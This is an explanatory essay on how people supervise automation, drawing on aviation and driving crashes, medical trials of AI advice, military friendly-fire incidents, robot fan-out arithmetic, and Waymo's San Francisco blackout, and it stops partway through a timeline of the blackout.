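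Speed takes longer because a single glance shows only where a car is. From directly behind, the main sign that a car has stopped is that its image grows. If W is the car's width, D its distance and v the speed at which the driver is approaching it, the image covers an angle of about W/D, which grows at this rate:

rate of growth ≈ W·v / D²

Hoffmann and Mortimer reported in 1996 that people begin to notice growth in a car's visual angle at around 0.003 radians per second. For a stationary car 5.7 feet wide, a driver approaching at 75 mph reaches that threshold about 460 feet away. This is just over four seconds before impact, and the time is useful only if the driver is looking at the road. The driver may have seen the car's lights long before, but may not have been able to tell that it was stationary without other clues, such as hazard lights or another driver swerving.

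### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012, after searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, about eight minutes after the captain had left the cockpit for a planned rest, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode without the normal protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

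One of the two co-pilots announced within seconds that he had the controls, which would be a fast takeover in the driving studies. But he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and slowed down. The speed readings recovered within about a minute of the disconnection, but by then the aircraft was already leaving the range in which it could fly normally. It stalled and fell with its nose up, at times losing more than 10,000 feet a minute. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

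The stall warning had sounded briefly at the start, and later sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. It then stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled, because the computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid below a measured speed of 60 knots and could not trigger the warning without them. This rule makes sense for an aircraft on the ground, but in this stall, holding the nose up kept the measured speed low and the warning silent. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the warning came back.

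Someone who already knew about the stall and the 60-knot rule could have interpreted this correctly, but for a pilot still trying to work out what was wrong, the warning made the correct action seem harmful. The flight director, which displays bars that guide the pilot's control of the aircraft, made the problem worse. Its bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and when visible they sometimes indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

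The crew noticed immediately that the autopilot had disconnected, so fading attention does not explain the accident. They had no accurate picture of the situation when they took over, and had to build one from instruments that had just been wrong and a misleading stall warning. Lack of skill was also a factor, though they may never have learned the skills they needed. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise on similar Airbuses and kept control, so the disconnection alone did not make the crash inevitable. The BEA recommended better training and asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, which would have shown the stall directly.

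### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

The handover on Air France 447 was unmistakable, but a driver supervising partial automation, which steers and controls the car's speed, may have to take over without any request. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026) describes two such cases. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit a stationary vehicle at night. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision.

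The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. Another driver had swerved around it shortly before.

Ford designed the car's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, because at that speed it was more likely to mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car and brake suddenly for no reason. The owner's manual did not specifically describe this limit. The separate automatic emergency braking system could in principle respond, but Ford did not expect it to recognise a stopped car with enough confidence in such conditions. The driver therefore had to respond to a stopped car himself, on a road where one was very unlikely.

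A camera in the Ford tracked his gaze. In the last five seconds he looked at the navigation screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. He glanced at the road between and after these looks for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, one second in total. These five seconds were almost the whole period in which he could have seen from the growth of the Honda's image that it was stationary.

The NTSB cited laboratory research on how much people can see in so short a time. Viewers could detect an obvious hazard in less than half a second of driving footage when half the clips contained one. In another study, where only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed 57% of the hazards. A driver who glances up at a nearly empty motorway is in a similar position to the viewers in the second study.

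Ford's monitoring system classed the driver as attentive throughout the five seconds. It issued an alert only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second look at the road normally restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, look at the road for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, while watching the road about 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 540 feet each time the driver looked away.

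The second crash, in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, exposed a different weakness, in how the car tracked its driver's gaze. The Ford was travelling at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit when it hit two stopped cars, killing their drivers. The camera recorded the Ford's driver looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds. A photograph taken two seconds before impact showed what appeared to be a phone in her hand, near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put a volunteer in the same position in another Mach-E, the system consistently counted looking at the phone as looking at the road.

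The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, has stricter criteria for its top scores.

| Behaviour | Ford's system in these cars | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added together | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated short looks |
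| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Counted as looking at the road | Detected as phone use |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system that met the European criteria should have detected his distraction. Detecting it might not have prevented the crash, because he had already received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and had gone back to the screen after each. A stricter system would probably need to do more than repeat the same warning.

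The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. The evidence for this is stronger in San Antonio, where police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. He had owned the car since it was new, and the NTSB judged that he understood the system. In Philadelphia, the NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14–0.19 g/dL, when the legal limit is 0.08, and thought cannabis might have made her impairment worse. She was also speeding through a work zone, so she might well have crashed even without BlueCruise. Alcohol may have contributed to the San Antonio crash too. The Honda's driver had probably been above 0.3 g/dL, which could be why he had stopped.

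Drivers also look at navigation screens when steering by hand, so two crashes are not enough to tell how much the automation added to the danger. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) concluded that drivers' situation awareness deteriorates under automation when they take up other tasks, but can be better than in manual driving when they have a reason to watch for hazards. The NTSB cited numerous studies of real driving in which people did more unrelated tasks and looked away for longer when partial automation was on. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that findings on mental effort are less consistent.

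There is also no reliable crash rate. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and the NTSB concluded that the federal database of such crashes was probably incomplete.

Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford told CNN the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The company said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Its statement does not contradict the NTSB's findings, because the problems were in what Ford had designed the system to do. The NTSB asked Ford to have its new vehicles track how short distractions add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and time alerts to keep looks away short. It also wanted emergency braking to stay on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Drivers could switch it off,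 although neither driver in the crashes had done so.

### Losing skill

Drivers who had used BlueCruise for a few months still knew how to brake. Skill loss is more plausible in work where automation takes over a difficult task for a long time, but there is less direct evidence for it than its prominence in the debate suggests.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, gradually removing the automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. Bainbridge had expected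 manual control to deteriorate too, so this small study supports only part of her argument. It also suggests that practising landings by hand would not improve the thinking skills that had weakened more.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. To find out how well doctors performed without the software once they were used to it, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

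| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. It remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

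The design cannot show that the AI caused the fall, because anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. The workload rose, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The table includes 795 examinations before the introduction and 1,382 in the equally long period after it. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Detection with AI in the later period was no higher than detection without it in the earlier one, although such software usually raises detection. A loss of skill could have cancelled out the software's help, or the later patients could have had fewer adenomas.

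Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had come to expect the software's markers, and that habit might disappear after a few weeks without the markers. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then switch it off for everyone and track their detection rates over the following weeks.

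## Accepting and rejecting a machine's advice

If the Polish doctors came to rely on the software's markers, that was a case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, over other available evidence. It can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked.

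Commission errors can occur even with unsophisticated technology. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the UK Post Office, where trust in a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. Anyone who believed the system had to accept that hundreds of these people had turned to theft and fraud, which was much less likely than a software fault.

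People also reject good advice. Meehl and his colleagues found that experts overruled a formula too often. Someone who simply becomes more sceptical will overrule more of the machine's right advice as well as more of its wrong advice.

### When checking makes things worse

Suppose a machine advises on a yes-or-no decision and a person makes the final choice. Let p be the machine's accuracy, a the share of its right advice that the person accepts, and r the share of its wrong advice that the person overrules. The final decision can be right in two ways. The machine is right and the person accepts its advice, which has probability p·a, or the machine is wrong and the person overrules it, which has probability (1−p)·r. Adding them gives:

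accuracy = p·a + (1−p)·r

If a machine's advice is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), and a person accepts 95% of the right advice (a = 0.95) and corrects 40% of the wrong advice (r = 0.4), the pair does slightly worse than the machine alone. In 1,000 cases, the machine is right in 900, and the person wrongly rejects 45 of those. The machine is wrong in the other 100, and the person corrects 40. The pair is therefore right in 895 cases, or 89.5%. The person loses more right answers than they gain because there is much more right advice to reject than wrong advice to correct.

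The person improves on the machine only if (1−p)·r is greater than p·(1−a). If a is fixed at 0.95 and r at 0.4, the person's contribution depends on how good the machine is.

| Machine's accuracy | Accuracy with the person | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.5% | +8.5 |
| 80% | 84.0% | +4.0 |
| 90% | 89.5% | −0.5 |
| 95% | 92.3% | −2.8 |
| 99% | 94.5% | −4.6 |

A person who rejects 5% of correct advice cannot improve on a 99% accurate machine, even by catching all its mistakes. A hospital that replaces its software with a more accurate version could therefore find that its doctors' checks, which used to reduce errors, now increase them.

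The formula counts all errors equally. If missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up, a doctor who lowers overall accuracy but catches more cancers may still be worth having. When there are more than two options, r should include only cases in which the person reaches the right answer, since someone can reject a wrong diagnosis and then choose another wrong one.

Overruling an accurate machine is hard to do well. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the machine is right 90% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the machine will be right in 18 of these and the person in 8. Someone who always trusts their own judgement will be right 80% of the time. To do better than the machine, they have to overrule it in the 8 cases without also overruling it in many of the 18, which requires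 some sense of when their own judgement is reliable.

### The students who trusted an aid they thought was poor

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment from her work with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in the 1990s. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed marked points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The aid stayed silent during 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction in another 6. The students knew that it could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

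| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figure of "about 6" follows from the other averages. Students without the aid did better on these 12 events than on the other 88, so the 12 may have been easier. But both groups faced the same events, and students with the aid missed far more of the 12. They still did better overall because the aid was usually right.

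The aid gave 94 instructions, of which 88 were right, so p was about 0.94. The students acted correctly on 94% of the right instructions and 35% of the wrong ones, which is close to the invented example. If they had followed every instruction, they would have got 88 of these 94 events right instead of about 85. They made up for those three or so events by noticing more than half of the events that the aid missed.

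Overconfidence in the aid does not fully explain these errors. On average, students estimated its reliability at about 82%, below the true figure of 94%. But students with higher estimates of how often the aid gave wrong instructions made fewer errors, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs were no better than individuals at catching the aid's failures. Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One likely reason is that an instruction on the screen gives a person something specific to check, whereas to catch something the aid missed, they have to keep watching everything.

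### Reliability, workload and accountability

People judge a machine partly by its record, but a short record provides little information. A machine that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right. The chance is 36% at 95% accuracy and 12% at 90%. An operator who has seen 20 correct recommendations therefore cannot tell an excellent machine from a mediocre one. Trust usually falls sharply after the first visible mistake and recovers slowly, so the operator may then reject good advice for a while.

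Workload affects whether people check a machine's advice, because checking takes attention that other tasks also need, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in their 1993 experiment with engine gauges. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify.

Employers often hold people responsible for outcomes to encourage them to check a machine's advice. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested this with airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible could make pilots more careful, or careful pilots could simply tend to feel responsible.

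People's reports of how much they rely on a machine's advice are also unreliable. In another simulator study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted they would only have reduced its power.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), reports the best-known medical experiment on how people respond to a machine's advice. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system but that the researchers had written themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' experience. The last column of the table applies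 the accuracy formula to the 40 mammograms, with p = 0.7.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions, and by one point. All three groups also rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions, so the less experienced radiologists both accepted wrong suggestions and rejected right ones.

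The experiment was harsher than ordinary practice. A hospital would be unlikely to buy software that was wrong in 30% of cases. The ten right suggestions at the start also made the software look more accurate than it was, because a system with 70% accuracy would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time. The results therefore show how far misplaced trust can mislead a radiologist, but they are weak evidence of how many cancers hospitals miss because of it.

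Another mammography study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, examined omission errors. Radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that many of them never examined the contrary evidence, so a reminder to weigh it would have come too late.

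### Doctors and language models

Language models can give a doctor a diagnosis with a fluent argument for it, which may make a mistake harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received recommendations without errors, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

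According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in the trial chose to consult ChatGPT. Neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the advice was enough to protect them from bad advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. Doctors given no advice on three cases would probably also have scored lower than those given the right answer.

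*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that measured their accuracy without AI support as a baseline. Correct AI support greatly increased the chance of an accurate decision, but incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a promising remedy. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with three planted errors. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light showing how accurate its advice on each case was likely to be. The researchers based this rating on an average across three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

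The traffic light varies from case to case, so it can raise a and r together, whereas a general warning mostly raises one while lowering the other. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the light and how much from the benchmark figure. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green and the doctor will get no warning of the error.

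Doctors in an earlier trial had the opposite problem and made little use of the good advice available to them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model scored higher on its own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that a later trial found a modest improvement, and that benefits may be larger when doctors have had AI training or the software is part of a collaborative workflow.

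Most of these trials used written cases, and evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared clinical notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot wholesale. However, the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

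### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations, to make different tasks comparable.

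Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One of the studies in the analysis used the same set-up for several tasks, including these two.

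| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, even if they accepted all of its right answers. In the review task, the right answers they rejected outnumbered the wrong ones they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The calculation about disagreements fits this hypothesis, which they did not test.

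The type of task also mattered. On decision tasks, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). For creating content, such as text or images, the estimated effect of combining them was positive but uncertain (g = 0.19, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, too few for a firm conclusion.

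The average does not show that people should leave the decision to the AI. The better performer is a demanding baseline, since an organisation may not know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better, and the law may require a person to decide anyway. The experiments were mostly run outside real workplaces, measured only the outcomes their designers chose, and left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone.

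Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons.

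The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The preprint is good evidence that the pattern did not disappear with newer AI, but its exact figures need independent checking.

### Do explanations help?

A common proposal is to have the machine give reasons for its advice. Whether this helps depends on how the reasons affect a, the rate at which people accept right advice, and r, the rate at which they reject wrong advice. Persuasive reasons make people agree more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, so a rises and r falls. Reasons that expose a mistake help people tell right advice from wrong, so both rates can rise. The figures below are invented.

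| Explanation | a | r | Accuracy with a 90% accurate machine | Accuracy with a 70% accurate machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.40 | 89.5% | 78.5% |
| Raises agreement | 0.98 | 0.20 | 90.2% | 74.6% |
| Helps tell right from wrong | 0.97 | 0.60 | 93.3% | 85.9% |

An explanation that only makes people agree with a machine more often does harm when the machine is less accurate, though it looks like a modest success when the machine is more accurate. An experimenter who tests the explanation only with a highly accurate machine, or who measures only how often people agree, could easily recommend it.

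This may explain why the evidence seems inconsistent. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had a significant effect, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give them less attention. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But the AI was clearly better than people at decision tasks, so explanations that merely persuaded people to agree with it would also have produced such gains. The analysis describes the finding as exploratory, and the experiments that used explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

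*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Explanations are probably more useful when they make the advice easier to check. If a program names the blood test behind its diagnosis, a doctor can look up the result, while a fluent paragraph about the disease may sound equally convincing whether or not the patient has it. To test whether an explanation helps, a study needs to include enough wrong advice and report a and r separately. Some designers instead require people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which a later section covers.

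### Patriot and Aegis

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the system's performance. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the board still considered the Patriot a "substantial success", and batteries appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

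According to SpaceNews, the board thought the Patriot system had too much autonomy and its crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones performed poorly, and crews could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors on the battlefield. The Army had earlier warning of the problem. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board, which called it "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

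Automation bias was only one of several causes, but Kahn and colleagues show how the Army's rules encouraged it. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, in which the Patriot fires by itself unless someone stops it. Critics said training consisted of rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgement. The Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged operators to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an attack on a target that the system had misidentified.

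The Army had this default because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to decide, but it was dangerous when most of the aircraft overhead were friendly. If one aircraft in 1,000 were hostile and the system labelled one friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile, about ten in eleven "hostile" labels would be wrong. An operator trained to react quickly to missiles would have had little reason to treat those labels differently.

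The US Navy's Aegis system has much the same functions as the Patriot. Both can identify a target automatically, recommend an attack for a person to carry out, or fire by themselves unless a person intervenes. But in the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may malfunction, and it places the responsibility on the crew.

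In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had been warned of a possible attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The crew seem to have misread the information under stress rather than deliberately rejected it, but in effect they overruled a system that was correct.

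The comparison shows that two services can use similar machines very differently, and that training and doctrine influence whether the operator's judgement or the machine's output prevails. It does not show which approach is safer, because the accidents happened 15 years apart in different kinds of combat and, like Gawron's aviation cases, cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

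## One person supervising many machines

Most of the operators described so far supervised one machine. A remote assistant at a robotaxi company answers requests from dozens of vehicles, and a programmer may have several AI agents writing code at once. This works because each machine needs a person's help only now and then, but it can fail when many need help at the same time.

### The attention budget

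In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used two times to calculate how many robots one person can run. The neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction time, IT, is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it occupies the person for the IT part. It therefore uses a share IT / (NT + IT) of the person's attention. Dividing the whole of that attention by one robot's share gives the number of robots the person can serve, which Olsen and Goodrich call the fan-out:

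fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = 1 + NT/IT

An ordinary car needs its driver almost constantly, so the time it can run unattended (its neglect time, or NT) is close to zero and a person can drive only one. A machine that runs for 30 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help has a fan-out of 61, meaning that one person could in theory run 61 of them. If it runs for only five minutes before needing the same help, the fan-out is 11.

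Designers can raise the fan-out by lengthening NT or shortening IT, but improving one can make the other worse. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator would be worse off. Slowing a robot down also lengthens NT, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but in many tasks it then gets less done.

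### Where the formula is too generous

The formula treats interaction time (IT) as fixed regardless of the number of machines. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood split it into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one to help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first part takes longer with more robots, and the second takes longer when their situations differ. If each machine runs for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, the formula gives a fan-out of 11. But if each additional machine adds five seconds to every interaction, the person can serve only seven.

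Measurements of NT can also be too high. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random and timed how long they ran before reaching the goal or getting stuck. People using the robots left them alone for much less time, because they stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and assigned shorter tasks when they did not trust a robot to cope.

Requests rarely arrive at regular intervals either. Suppose one assistant handles the full 61 vehicles, but requests come at random times and the answers vary in length around an average of 30 seconds. Queueing theory predicts that about six vehicles will be stopped at any moment, for an average of more than three minutes each. With 30 vehicles, the average stop falls to just under a minute, but the assistant is idle about half the time. An employer that cuts this idle time as waste will make the waits longer.

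How requests are displayed also affects operators' performance. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* treats the operator as a server and the robots as a queue. It describes an earlier experiment in which telling operators which robots needed help improved performance. But operators who saw one request at a time, in order of arrival, did worse than those who saw the entire queue.

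The formula also assumes that each machine needs help independently of the others. Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assume that the robots in a team perform independent tasks. This assumption can fail for robotaxis, because a single event can affect all of them even when they are on separate trips.

### When every vehicle needs help at once

Suppose a company has 300 vehicles on the road and ten remote assistants, each of whom takes 30 seconds to answer a request. These numbers are illustrative and are not from Waymo, which is discussed below. Together the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each vehicle sends a request every 30 minutes, so about ten arrive each minute and half of the assistants' time is free.

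Then the traffic lights fail across the city, and each vehicle needs help after every five minutes of driving. At first 60 requests arrive each minute, three times as many as the assistants can handle.

The queue eventually stops growing because a vehicle waiting for an answer makes no new requests. It levels off when the vehicles still driving send 20 requests a minute, the rate at which the assistants clear them. Each vehicle sends one request per five minutes of driving, so 100 vehicles are still driving at that point. The other 200 are stopped, each for about ten minutes at a time.

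About 125 vehicles are stopped after five minutes and more than 170 after ten, so most of the full queue of 200 has already formed if a manager waits ten minutes to see whether the trouble passes. If requests return to their normal rate once the queue reaches 200, the assistants need about 15 minutes to clear it.

| Change during the emergency | Vehicles stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
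| None | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 20 assistants instead of ten | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 seconds per answer instead of 30 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| A request every 10 minutes instead of every 5 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| A request every 20 minutes instead of every 5 | about 7 | about 30 seconds |

To keep up with a request every five minutes, the company would need at least 28 assistants, nearly three times its normal staff, available within minutes. Cutting requests requires no extra staff, but it is safe only if the vehicles don't need the answers.

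### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a large robotaxi service. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote assistants respond to specific requests from a vehicle, whose software can use or reject their advice. They do not drive the vehicles or watch them continuously.

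Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days after the blackout, gives the company's explanation. Its vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests came in a "concentrated spike" and a backlog built up.

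Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that the vehicles had coped early in the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reported. He said slower responses left some of them stopped at intersections as the blackout continued into the evening.

The fullest public record is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the state regulator. It repeats Waymo's figures of 829 vehicles in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. The vehicle eventually drove on in 96% of these stoppages. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says people had to retrieve vehicles in at least 63 cases.

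Not all of the stopped vehicles needed an answer. Waymo noted in its filing that without reviewing each stoppage, nobody can be certain that the vehicle needed the assistance it received.

SFMTA's filing also describes three cases in which Waymo vehicles obstructed the fire department.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:20 | The first firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it so that other units can get in |
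| 17:14 | The city sends out an ambulance, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 17:28 | Staff call Waymo's hotline for first responders about the ambulance |
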